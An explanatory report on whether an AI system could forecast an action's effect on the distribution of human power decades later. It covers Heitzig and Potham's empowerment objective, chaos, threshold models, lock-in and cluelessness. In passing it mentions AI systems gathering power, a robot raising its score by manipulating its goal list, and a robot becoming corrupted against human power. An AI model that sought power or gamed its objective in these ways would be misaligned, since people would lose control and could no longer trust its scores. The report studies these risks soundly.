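# Estimating an Action's Effects on Who Holds Power Decades Later: Chaos, Cluelessness and Evaluation Horizons

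## The question and the measures of power it is asked about

Human power is a person's ability to achieve many different goals they might have. Some proposals would have an artificial intelligence (AI) system choose its actions by their long-term effect on human power, counting both how much power people have and how equally they share it. The proposals respond to two worries in AI safety research. A capable system may gather power for itself, because power helps with almost any task. People may also lose control little by little as they hand decisions to machines, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Proponents hope that a system with human power as its objective would avoid both.

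Such a system has to estimate how an action today changes the distribution of power years or decades later, and it is far from clear that anyone can do this. Who governs a region in thirty years may depend on a close vote, an illness or a chance meeting, and such small differences can grow until two histories that began almost alike have little in common.

An action and an alternative to it each lead to a probability distribution over how much power each person has at a date T, decades later. The question is whether anyone, human or machine, can tell in advance how the two distributions differ, well enough to base the choice on that difference.

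This report uses one example throughout. An AI adviser works for a regional government that has money either to train the members and staff of local councils or to build a central analysis office in the regional capital. Training might leave many towns able to run their own affairs. The office might give whoever governs the region better information and therefore more control. T is thirty years after the choice.

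### Actual and expected differences

An action's actual difference is the gap between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. Suppose the region trains its councils, and thirty years later a woman from a small farming party heads the government. If the region had built the office instead, an election in year twelve would have gone the other way and a banker's son would hold her post. Nobody will ever observe this difference, because only one of the two histories takes place.

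The expected difference is the gap between the probability-weighted averages of the outcomes with and without the action. If the farming party has the same chance of governing in year thirty under either project, the expected difference is zero, no matter how much the two histories differ.

The cases of the farming party and the banker's son concern the identity of power-holders, meaning which particular people, families, parties or states hold power at a given date. The concentration of power is how unequally power is spread, regardless of who holds it. A change of government replaces the people at the top but may leave the concentration of power unchanged.

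Some invented figures show how the actual difference in concentration can differ from the expected one. Suppose power in year thirty is either dispersed, which scores 1.0 on a scale explained below, or concentrated, which scores 0.68. The chance of dispersed power is 60% with training and 50% with the office. The expected scores are then 0.87 and 0.84, a difference of 0.03. If chance events have made the two histories independent by that time, training scores 0.32 higher than the office in 30% of cases, the same in 50% and 0.32 lower in 20%. Training is still the better choice in expectation. The adviser can identify it as such without forecasting which case will occur, but needs some grounds for assigning 60% to one option and 50% to the other.

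### From goals to individual power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have proposed a detailed objective of this kind. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) presents a first version and a small experiment. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they rederived the formulas, largely from axioms, meaning conditions they think any such measure should meet. The formulas below come from the 2026 paper.

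A goal, in this framework, is a set of states of the world that a person might want to reach. The AI system, which Heitzig and Potham call the robot, neither knows nor guesses which goals people actually have. It considers a wide range of possible ones and asks of each how well the person would do if they pursued it. The answer is the goal-attainment capability C. If the present state already fulfils the goal, C is 1. If the world has reached a final state that does not fulfil it, C is 0. In every other state,

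C(now) = γₕ × expected value of C(next period)

so that C is the probability of reaching the goal, marked down for delay. The number γₕ is a discount factor: a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of an outcome once for each further period of delay. If a council has an 80% chance of reopening its bus line in exactly five years, and γₕ is 0.99 a year, its capability for that goal is 0.8 × 0.99⁵, or 0.76. A smaller γₕ shifts the measure towards goals within quick reach. The axioms do not force this formula. They narrow the choice to a family of formulas, from which Heitzig and Potham take the simplest, and they call that choice pragmatic.

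Individual power I combines one person's capabilities across all the possible goals:

I = log₂ ( C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … )

The unit is the bit. A person who can bring about any one of eight goals at will has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a person with two such goals has 1 bit. The exponent ζ, which must exceed 1, expresses a preference for reliability. At ζ = 2, two goals that a person can attain for certain give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂ (4 × 0.25), which is 0 bits. At ζ = 1 the two situations would score alike. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly for its symmetry: someone who chooses freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and someone for whom a fair lottery picks the outcome has minus log₂ k. (The lottery case assumes that the present state fulfils none of the goals. Their main derivation requires every state to fulfil at least one, and I then never falls below zero.)

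The score depends heavily on the list of goals. If the modeller splits every goal of one resident into two variants, each as attainable as the original, that resident gains a full bit although nothing in the region has changed. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and, in an appendix, sketch a remedy that counts every state of the model as a goal. This removes the separate list, but the score then depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

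Empowerment, an older measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, does not depend on goals. It is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions could transmit to future states of the world. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct a case in which the two measures disagree. A person has four possible goals and three moves. Under one robot policy, the person can flip seven switches freely but can reach none of the goals; empowerment is 9 bits, and every C is 0. Under the other, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the goals, yet empowerment is only 3.7 bits. The first policy leaves the person like a council that can redesign its letterhead in many ways but cannot keep its school open. "The effect on human power" therefore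 has no definite value until someone chooses a measure, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

### From one person to a population

Present aggregate power P combines the individual power of everyone alive at one date:

P = −log₂ ( 2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … )

Take two people, one with 3 bits and one with 1 bit, and set ξ = 1. The sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, and P is 0.68. Now move one bit from the stronger person to the weaker, so that each has 2. The sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, and P is 1.0. The two people have 4 bits between them both times, and P rises only because they share them equally. (These are the two scores in the invented figures above.)

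The parameter ξ sets how strongly P protects people with little power. At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no gain to the other can offset the loss in P. Heitzig and Potham fixed ξ at 1 in the 2025 version to protect what they call a person's last binary choice. In 2026 they left ξ open and proved that gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each cannot outweigh the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect a resident's last bit against the gains of a million neighbours, ξ would have to be about 20, and forecasting P would then largely mean forecasting the power of the least powerful resident.

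One of the axioms, anonymity, makes P depend only on how many people have how much power. If the two people in the calculation are exchanged, P stays at 0.68. An adviser with this objective therefore has no direct reason to prefer that the farmer or the banker's son governs in year thirty. This removes only part of the forecasting problem, because who governs can still affect how power is spread. For example, one of the two might dissolve the local councils while the other would leave them alone. How often such differences arise is an empirical question, and much of the case for or against long-range estimates depends on the answer.

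P also measures more than concentration. Two people with 2.77 and 1.5 bits of power have the same P as two people with 2 bits each, because a higher total can offset inequality. P depends on the number of people too. If everyone has the same power and ξ = 1, P equals that power minus log₂ of the population, so when a region's population grows by a fifth, its P falls by 0.26 bits without anyone becoming weaker. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between dispersed and concentrated power in the example, so population change over thirty years would need its own forecast, at least where the two projects affect births or migration differently. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings and do not try to solve them.

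In a variant in the 2026 appendix, Heitzig and Potham combine each person's power over a lifetime before combining across people, so it matters who holds the power. Suppose that in one history two residents take turns having 3 bits and 1 bit over two periods, and in another the same resident has the 3 bits both times. The main version scores these histories the same, since P is the same in every period. In the variant, with ξ = 2, the other exponents at 1 and no discounting, taking turns scores 0.36 and the fixed order scores −0.09, though the two still tie at ξ = 1. An adviser with that objective would have to forecast whether the same people continue to have the least power, which is harder than forecasting how many people are in that position.

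### From one date to the long term

Long-term aggregate power L runs over all future periods. Writing P₀ for present aggregate power now, P₁ for its value one period later and so on, and E for the expected value over all the ways the future might go,

L = −log₂ E[ ( 2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ 2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ² 2^(−ηP₂) + … )^ρ ]

A larger η favours smoother power over time, and a larger ρ gives the robot more reason to reduce uncertainty. When ρ = 1, the expected value splits into one term for each date, so the adviser needs only the probability distribution of P at each date under each project, which is the comparison the question is about. With any other ρ, the adviser must also know how good and bad years cluster within a single history. The 2025 objective amounts to the case ρ = 1.

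The robot's own discount factor, γᵣ, sets how much weight later periods get relative to earlier ones. Year 30 has 74% of the present year's weight at an annual factor of 0.99, but only 21% at 0.95. If the series is infinite, these percentages are also the shares of the total weight that fall in year 30 or later. A difference of 0.04 in γᵣ therefore strongly affects how much the adviser's choice depends on estimates of distant effects.

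An evaluation horizon is how far ahead a decision-maker counts the consequences of an action. A discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later consequences, while a model that ends at a fixed date ignores everything after that date. The mathematics of 2026 assumes a model with final states, so anyone who applies it has to choose an end date as well as a discount factor.

The far future still matters here even under a fairly strong discount, because γᵣ multiplies the terms 2^(−ηP) rather than P itself, and those terms grow without limit as P falls. With η = 1, a year in which P is 1 contributes 0.5 to the sum, and a year in which P is −3 contributes 8. At an annual factor of 0.95, that bad year would still contribute 1.7 if it were thirty years away, more than three times as much as an ordinary year today. The adviser's estimate of L can therefore depend heavily on the probability it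 assigns to a severe loss of power in the distant future, which is hard to check.

In the council example, again with η and ρ at 1, the expected term for year 30 is 0.55 with training and 0.5625 with the office. A lower term is better because the logarithm has a minus sign. Discounting shrinks the gap of 0.0125 to 0.0092 with a discount factor of 0.99 and to 0.0027 with a factor of 0.95. If the same gap held in every year, L would be 0.03 bits higher with training, whatever the discount factor.

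The robot picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term power that the robot computes for the action and βᵣ sets how strongly it favours actions with higher Q. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to always taking the highest-scoring action because the measure may miss some aspect of power and the model may be wrong. In their 2025 experiment βᵣ was 5. At that value, a 0.03-bit advantage for training would lead the adviser to recommend it 53% of the time.

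Heitzig and Potham also consider using L as a limit on an AI system that pursues some other task. An action would be permissible only if its expected long-term result were at least as good as holding P at today's level for ever. This would require a more accurate forecast than choosing between two projects does, because an error that shifts every future value of P by the same amount under both projects cancels out when they are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with today's level.

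### What the adviser would have to know

All of these quantities are calculated from a world model, which an agent uses to compute the probabilities of what follows each action. Heitzig and Potham require it to contain the possible states of the world, the actions open to the robot and to every person in each state, the probability of each next state, the sets of possible goals, and a rule for how each person would behave given any goal they might have. A computer can then calculate the quantities by starting from the final states and working backwards to the present.

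For the regional adviser, this requires a very large model. Even a model that recorded only whether each of twenty councils is competent would have about a million possible states for every year. It would also have to run well past T, since a person's power in year thirty is their chance of attaining goals after year thirty. Because C depends on the robot's own policy, the model must also include what the adviser itself will be doing by then.

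The human part is difficult for a different reason. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that capability is counterfactual, because it depends on how a person would fare in pursuing goals they may never have had. Records of how people behaved cannot supply these probabilities. The guarantees they prove for the modelled person hold for the real one only as far as the model is accurate. No records exist for the residents of year thirty, some of whom are not yet born.

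In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham say that training a suitable world model is difficult and leave it "out of scope". They warn that mistakes in training, the choice of goals or the level of detail could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, which they call "wishful thinking". In the council example, this would be a model in which the adviser's favourite project always leads to capable towns.

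An appendix deals with one long-term hazard, the failure of the AI system itself. The modeller can add a chance in each period that the robot stops working. Heitzig and Potham suggest a rate above 1 − γᵣ, which at an annual factor of 0.99 means more than 1% a year. This risk would count against the central office if it worked only with the adviser's help, whereas trained councils would keep much of their ability without that help. The modeller can also add a chance that the robot becomes corrupted and works against human power from then on. Both adjustments favour choices that leave people less dependent on the system, but someone has to choose the failure and corruption rates.

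Researchers have so far applied these measures only to toy settings. In the 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham put a robot and one simulated human in a small grid of cells with a locked door, and counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, without any information about which cell the human wanted to reach. Its discount factor was 0.99 per move, not per year, and with only one human there was no distribution of power to measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed individual power in 50,000 random situations, each one step long. Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on estimating the measures when the world model is too large for exact calculation, but it does not appear to be out as of early November 2026. The companion manuscript that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention is instead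 about how a robot could raise its score by manipulating the list of goals.

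## Mathematical models: how small differences grow and when their average effect fades

Even if someone built a world model of the region, it would start from imperfect data. The adviser might misjudge one council member's loyalty or miss a factory owner's plan to leave. How far ahead the model stays useful depends on how these errors change over the simulated years. Mathematicians and physicists have studied this in systems far simpler than a regional government, most famously in weather models.

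### Sensitive dependence

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across the problem by accident while running a simplified weather model with twelve variables. To look more closely at one stretch of the results, he restarted the computer from numbers on an old printout. The printout gave three decimal places, but the computer calculated with more. According to his account, quoted in *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), the new run repeated the old one at first. Then the two began to differ in the last decimal place. The differences doubled about every four simulated days, and all resemblance disappeared during the second month.

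The timing is consistent with the four-day doubling rate. Rounding to three decimal places introduces an error of at most 0.0005. An error of that size grows to about 1 after eleven doublings, or 44 days.

Lorenz had run into sensitive dependence, in which very small differences in a system's initial state grow until the outcomes no longer resemble each other. Such a system can be fully deterministic, meaning that exactly the same state always leads to the same future, but nobody can measure its state exactly.

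In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) reduced the growth of small differences to a short rule, an idealised version of how each peak in a model of heated fluid determines the next. The rule applies to numbers between 0 and 1. If a number is below one half, the rule doubles it. If it is above one half, the rule subtracts it from 1 and doubles the result. Starting at 0.2 gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, repeating forever. Starting at 0.201 gives similar values at first, but 0.272 instead of 0.4 after seven steps and 0.912 instead of 0.4 after nine. The gap doubles at every step, growing from 0.001 to 0.512.

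Now reduce the initial error a thousandfold, to 0.000001. The gap of 0.13 that took seven steps to appear now takes seventeen. In general, the time T for which a forecast stays within a tolerated error is

T = d × log₂ (Δ / δ)

where d is the time in which errors double, δ is the initial error and Δ is the tolerated error. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the field, give the same formula in natural logarithms and point out that T depends mainly on the growth rate and only weakly on the two errors. If Δ is as large as the ordinary spread of outcomes, T is the predictability horizon, the time beyond which a forecast does no better than a base rate.

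Measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about ten doubling times (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97), or about forty days in Lorenz's weather model. How far ahead the regional adviser can forecast depends heavily on d, the doubling time. If errors about regional politics doubled every five years, a thirty-year forecast would need an initial error no larger than 1/64 of the tolerated error, which sounds feasible. If they doubled every year, the initial error could be no larger than about a billionth of the tolerated error.

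The formula assumes a single growth rate, which real systems often lack. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophical paper on the butterfly effect, Park notes that errors at the scale of a few kilometres in weather models multiply quickly, but how far they spread to larger scales varies a great deal. Park adds that under the full equations for fluids, forecasts are impossible beyond a finite time, however precise the data. No one can shield a chaotic system from outside disturbances either. Park cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation for two oxygen atoms that collide repeatedly in a closed container. By the 56th collision, the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe has noticeably changed where they meet.

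### Is political history chaotic?

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly small differences double in political history, and it is hard to see how anyone could. In 1963, Lorenz did not know the atmosphere's prediction horizon either; his results allowed for anything from a few days to a few centuries. He named two ways to find out. One is to run a realistic model twice from nearly identical starting points and watch the runs separate. The other is to wait for an analogue, a state of the atmosphere that observers cannot distinguish from an earlier one, and see how long the two sequences stay alike. Political scientists have no accepted equations to run, and no two regions have ever been that similar. Some simulations of players learning a game are chaotic, but a growth rate measured in one applies only to that simulation.

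Scholars have disagreed about whether chaos theory applies to history. In 1991 the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey and the philosopher George Reisch argued in the journal *History and Theory* that history resembles a chaotic system. McCloskey inferred that historians cannot dismiss small events. Reisch concluded that general laws cannot connect distant events, so historians have to tell the story stage by stage. Paul Roth and Thomas Ryckman objected in 1995 that the comparison is only a metaphor, because chaos theory is about systems with specified variables and equations, and historians have neither.

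The objection seems right that T can't be calculated without variables to put into its formula. It doesn't refute the older observation that small events sometimes have large effects, but that observation is weaker than a claim of chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* entry discusses two examples from the mathematician Henri Poincaré that show the difference. In one, the slightest nudge decides which way a cone balanced on its tip falls. In the other, a falling roof tile kills a man walking to work, but would have missed him if he had set out a moment earlier. The cone has only one unstable position, whereas a chaotic system is unstable at nearly every point of its range.

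A close election is like the cone, in that a few votes decide who governs on polling day, while in most weeks a few changed minds have no noticeable effect. The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes a weak form of sensitive dependence, in which nearby histories eventually separate but perhaps only at a steady rate, from a strong form, in which the gap grows exponentially. If the gap grew in proportion to its initial size and the time elapsed, data a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecasting horizon a thousandfold. An adviser who knows only that small events can matter therefore does not know whether better data would help.

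### Thresholds

Revolutions and protests can be sensitive to small differences because each person's decision to join may depend on how many others have joined, which has little to do with chaos. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

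If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The average threshold has risen by 0.01, and the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1. If an observer knew that one threshold between 1 and 99 was missing and that an extra person had the next threshold up, but not which threshold was missing, the riot could stop at any size from 1 to 99, with an average of 50.

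The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on a similar idea. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. A trivial event can make the opposition look slightly larger, so that a few people stop hiding their views. Their example encourages others, and a government that seemed unshakeable can lose its support. Kuran later applied the theory to the East European revolutions of 1989, which surprised leaders, participants and observers. He argued that the citizens of these countries had misled one another, and even themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

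If Kuran is right, long-range forecasters face a serious difficulty, because people conceal the thresholds that decide the outcome. Revolutions of this kind can change how concentrated power is as well as who holds it. But the theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand, so it fits both a revolution that surprises everyone and a year in which nothing happens.

The extreme sensitivity of Granovetter's model also depends on the assumption that each person acts if, and only if, their threshold is met. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced this rule with a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the number of participants approaches the threshold, and they let people drop out again. In one version, when a single person in the crowd of 100 is rioting, someone with threshold 2 has a 45% chance of joining in the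 next round, and someone with threshold 3 has a 40% chance. The riot therefore rarely stops because one threshold is missing from the crowd. Across the whole range of situations, people departed from the exact rule only about 3% of the time on average, yet most of the unpredictability disappeared.

A little randomness in individuals can therefore make the crowd easier to predict, and this effect grows with group size. Randomness can also occasionally set off a crowd that would never move under Granovetter's rule because too few people are ready to act first. Granovetter did not test his model against data, and Macy and Evtushenko's findings come from simulations, so the two papers show only how much the models' predictions depend on an assumption about individual behaviour.

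Threshold models can also make an action's effect easier to foresee. Granovetter considered a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. In his model, if the standard deviation is 12, the riot stops growing at about 4 people. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins. A policy that slightly widened the range of opinion across a whole population could therefore have a large average effect, and someone who knew the distribution could predict that effect without knowing any individual's threshold. However, it is hard to know that a population is near such a tipping point.

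In Granovetter's basic model nobody leaves the riot, so the number of rioters never falls and always stops changing eventually. Whether it stops at 1 rioter or 100, it stays there until something else disturbs the crowd. A chaotic system, by contrast, never settles, so the effects of an action keep changing unpredictably.

### Mixing

Because small differences grow, no one can predict a single history for long. But the adviser compares probabilities, and in many chaotic systems these converge even though individual histories diverge.

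Put a drop of ink in a glass of water and stir. Wherever the drop went in, the ink ends up spread through the whole glass. A system is mixing if its probabilities behave in this way. If A is an event now and B an event at a later time t,

P(B at time t, given A now) → P(B) as t increases

where P(B) is the ordinary long-run probability of B. Someone who knows whether A happened has an advantage in predicting B at first, and eventually has none.

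The most important result in Park's paper is that an action can change what happens much later while hardly changing its probability. Suppose a butterfly in Brazil flapped its wings, and long afterwards a tornado struck a particular place in Texas. Without the flap, the later weather would in effect have been a new draw from the range of possible weather. Tornadoes are rare at any given place and hour, so the new draw would very probably have contained no tornado there. The flap made an actual difference, but the probability of the tornado was practically the same with or without it, so the expected difference is close to zero. Park recalls that Lorenz made a similar point in 1972, when he said that if a flap can help set off a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one.

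Park (2023), in an earlier version of *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, illustrated the result with the baker's map, which treats a square as dough. The map stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. After two rounds, whether a grain in the dough ends up in the top half depends on which quarter of the width it started in, so a baker can easily control the outcome.

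After eleven rounds, the starting positions form 2,048 thin vertical stripes that lead alternately to the bottom and top halves. Moving a grain sideways by the width of one stripe reverses the result. But if the baker can place a grain only to within a hundredth of the square's width, its chance of ending up in the top half is between 48.8% and 51.2% wherever the baker aims. Although each grain's starting position still determines where it ends up, the baker can no longer use this to get the result they want.

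The head of government in year thirty is like the tornado. Any particular person has only a small chance of holding the post, so the two projects would very probably lead to different people holding it. Park contrasts the tornado with sunshine in the Mojave Desert, which is likely on almost any day, whatever happened long before. If dispersed power is as likely in the region as sunshine in the desert, the choice of project will almost certainly change who heads the government but probably not change how concentrated power is. Philosophers call ignorance of distant effects "simple cluelessness" when, as with the butterfly, the reasons for expecting good and bad effects are symmetrical.

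Whether politics is mixing is a separate question. Park notes that chaos is notoriously difficult to prove rigorously even for abstract systems, and that a proof requires many simplifying assumptions. The equation above is exact only in the limit of infinite time, so an action can still shift the probabilities for as long as mixing takes. Some differences also never spread. In the baker's map, the distance between two grains that start one directly above the other halves every round. An appendix to Park's paper therefore adds the condition that the butterfly's flap is a change that does spread.

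The probabilities in a mixing system can also change over time. The seasons and the changing chemistry of the air, for example, alter the long-run probability of a tornado. Park shows that different starting states end up with the same changing probabilities. An action that alters the conditions themselves, such as the atmosphere's composition, can therefore have an expected effect that outlasts any effect of a flap. Similarly, the adviser might ask whether a project changes only the region's present situation or also the rules by which that situation develops.

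### How fast an expected difference fades

An action's effect washes out when the expected difference it makes shrinks towards zero over time. A model with two states can show how fast this happens. Suppose that each year power in the region is either dispersed or concentrated. Dispersed power has a 2% chance of becoming concentrated the next year, and concentrated power has a 3% chance of becoming dispersed. All the rates in the two-state examples are invented. Over the long run, power is dispersed in 3/(2 + 3), or 60%, of years.

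Let p be the chance that power is dispersed this year. Next year's chance is

0.98p + 0.03(1 − p) = 0.03 + 0.95p

The constant 0.03 is the same under both projects, so it cancels out when the adviser compares them. The gap between the two chances shrinks by 5% each year.

Suppose training the councils raises the chance of dispersed power by 10 percentage points at the start. After 30 years the difference is 10 × 0.95³⁰, or 2.1 points, and after 100 years it is 0.06 points. Summed over all years, the differences come to 0.1/(1 − 0.95), or 2 extra expected years of dispersed power, about 1.6 of which fall within the first 30. The total effect is finite and mostly early, even without discounting later years.

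The earlier example assumed a 10-point difference in year thirty. In this model, the projects would have to differ by 47 points at the start for a 10-point difference to remain in year thirty. If they differ by only 10 points at the start, the expected difference in aggregate power in year thirty is 0.007 bits, compared with 0.03 bits in the earlier example.

The sum of the two switching chances determines how fast an initial difference fades. Half of the difference is gone after about 14 years if the sum is 5% a year, and after about 69 years if it is 1%. To judge whether an effect on the concentration of power will last thirty years, one therefore has to estimate how often the region switches between the two states, which is much easier than predicting when it will switch.

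The model gives the probabilities for each project but does not specify how the two histories are related. If the chance events after the choice are unrelated in the two histories, as in the earlier example, the histories differ in whether power is concentrated 48% of the time in the long run. If the same chance events occur in both, a scandal that would concentrate power in a dispersed region leaves an already concentrated one unchanged, and once the two histories match, they stay matched. If they differ at the start in 10% of cases, they still differ in year thirty in only 2.1% of cases.

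The expected difference is 2.1 points in year thirty either way. Park illustrates the same contrast with a sneeze in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze has no effect on the tornado, while a butterfly's flap long before may change whether it happens at all, but neither makes a tornado more or less likely in expectation. So we cannot tell from the fading of an action's expected effect whether the action made no difference or a large, unpredictable one. We also cannot conclude that an action has no expected effect just because small events change history.

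### When an expected difference lasts

Every difference in the two-state model fades because the region can leave either state. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a distribution of power, that people are very unlikely to reverse once they have reached it. In the extreme case, the region can never leave that state, but a single such state is not enough to make an effect permanent. Suppose concentrated power lasts for ever once established, while dispersed power still has a 2% chance of ending each year. The initial 10-point gap now shrinks by only 2% a year and adds up to 5 extra expected years of dispersed power. It still fades to nothing, because the region eventually ends up with concentrated power under either project.

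A difference can be permanent only if there are at least two outcomes that the region cannot leave. Suppose that, in the earlier example with switching chances of 2% and 3%, there is also a 0.5% chance each year that the present state becomes permanent, whichever it is. The share of the initial gap that lasts forever is the chance of lock-in divided by the sum of that chance and the two switching chances, which is 0.5/5.5, or one eleventh. The 10-point gap therefore leaves a permanent difference of about 0.9 points.

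| Difference in the chance of dispersed power (percentage points) | Start | Year 10 | Year 30 | Year 100 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region can leave both states | 10 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Concentrated power is permanent | 10 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Either state can become permanent | 10 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In year thirty, the effect is larger in the model where only concentrated power is permanent. The effect in the model with two permanent outcomes becomes larger only after more than a century. But a 0.9-point effect that lasts forever adds up to more than any effect that lasts a finite number of years, so an adviser who counted all future years equally would base the decision almost entirely on the chance of lock-in.

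The need for two outcomes applies to all models with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, except those that run in a strict cycle. If there is only one outcome that the region cannot leave, the region eventually reaches it from every starting point. If there is none, the region keeps moving among the same states in the same long-run proportions, wherever it started. An "outcome" here can also be a group of states, such as all the situations possible under one constitution.

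This applies to rule changes too. Suppose training leads the councils to win a charter that raises the yearly chance of returning to dispersed power from 3% to 4%. While the charter lasts, the long-run share of years with dispersed power is 67% instead of 60%. But the charter is part of the region's situation. Its benefit is permanent only if nobody can repeal it and if, in the history without training, nobody could adopt a similar one later. If a future government can do either, the expected difference fades at a rate that depends on how often governments repeal or adopt such charters.

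Switching chances can also fall over time. If both shrink by 5% a year from their initial 2% and 3%, the effect levels off at 3.6 of the original 10 points, although a switch always remains possible. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could make lock-in more likely. If they are right, using switching rates from past centuries would underestimate distant effects.

Granovetter's riot fits this description. If thresholds are exact and no one can leave, a crowd that stops at 1 rioter stays there permanently, as does a crowd that reaches 100. Macy and Evtushenko introduced small random deviations, which allow a crowd to leave either state, and an initial advantage can then fade.

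### Errors in the equations

The examples so far have assumed that the model's rule is correct. A mistake in the rule itself is a structural model error, and better data about the starting point cannot fix it. If a modeller starts Lorenz's doubling rule from exactly the right value, 0.2, but multiplies by 1.99 instead of 2, the model gives 0.60 after seven steps, while the true value is 0.40. This half-percent error in the rule produces a slightly larger final error than the initial error of 0.001 did in the earlier example.

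Boffetta and colleagues list both inexact laws and inexact measurement as sources of unpredictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "faithful model assumption" for the belief that a model and its possible states closely match the real system and what it can do. According to the entry, this assumption appears to be inadequate for nonlinear models. In a nonlinear system, effects are not proportional to their causes, so a small error in the model can produce a large error in the forecast.

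The rounding errors in Lorenz's computer were less harmful. Motter and Campbell explain that, for a chosen length of time, a rounded calculation stays close to an exact history of the same model that began from a slightly different state. So Lorenz's second run was as representative of the model's weather as the first. A simulation can be useless for forecasting one history and still give a fair picture of the range of histories, which is what the adviser needs. But that range comes from the model, so it helps only if the equations are good enough.

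Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argued in 2014 that even probability forecasts can fail when a model's equation is slightly wrong. They imagined a forecaster who has unlimited computing power and allows properly for uncertainty about the starting state, but whose simple population model has such an error. The forecaster's probabilities soon became badly misleading. William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg replied that the argument relies on an analogy between this simple model and many others, including climate models, which differ from it in ways that may matter, such as what modellers use them to predict. Their reply limits the conclusion, but a modeller still needs a particular reason to think that a given model's errors are harmless for the question at hand.

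For the adviser's question, a mistake about the initial effect matters more than one about how fast the gap shrinks, because it could reverse the gap's direction. Suppose the switching chances add up to 3% instead of the assumed 5%. The 10-point gap then leaves 4.0 points in year thirty instead of 2.1. If they add up to 10%, it leaves 0.4 points. The estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or five, but training would still come out ahead. If trained councils were in fact easier for a strong governor to take over, the estimate would have the wrong sign from the first year.

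The hardest error to detect is confusing a state that the region very rarely leaves with one it can never leave. If the chance of leaving a state is 0.1% a year, there is an 82% chance that the region will stay in it for 200 years, just as if it were permanent. If both of the region's states had the same 0.1% chance of being left each year, the 10-point gap would still be 8.2 points after a century and would eventually add up to 50 expected years of dispersed power. If both were permanent, the sum would grow without limit. No record of the region's past could settle which of the two models is right.

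## The philosophical argument from cluelessness

Philosophers came to the problem of distant effects through consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. Most of those consequences lie in a future that nobody can foresee, so a consequentialist may have no idea which actions are right. Philosophers call this ignorance cluelessness. An AI adviser that ranks projects by their long-term effect on human power has the same problem, whichever moral theory is correct.

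### Lenman's argument

The philosopher James Lenman gave the argument its best-known form in his 2000 paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes the story Lenman used to introduce it. A century before the birth of Jesus, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany and kills almost everyone. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman, Angie. If Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, Richard's mercy also led to the deaths of the millions Hitler killed.

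The steps below follow MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), a handout for an ethics course:

1. Actions that change which people are later born usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace. So do the actions that lead up to them.
2. Many of the most important actions change who is born, and a very large number of trivial ones lead up to actions that do.
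3. The foreseeable consequences of all these actions are therefore a tiny part of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, people therefore hardly ever know whether they are acting rightly.

Lenman took this as a reason to reject consequentialism. He argued that everyone knows Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, so a theory that puts this in doubt must be false. The adviser doesn't need to decide whether consequentialism is true, but the first three steps already suggest that it can't know which project will lead to a better distribution of power.

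The first step depends on how many different combinations of chromosomes one pair of parents can produce in a child, which Shiller puts at about 70 trillion. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. Both people then reach every later point of their journeys at a different time, so they delay or speed up others by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The different child will do different things in life and affect further conceptions.

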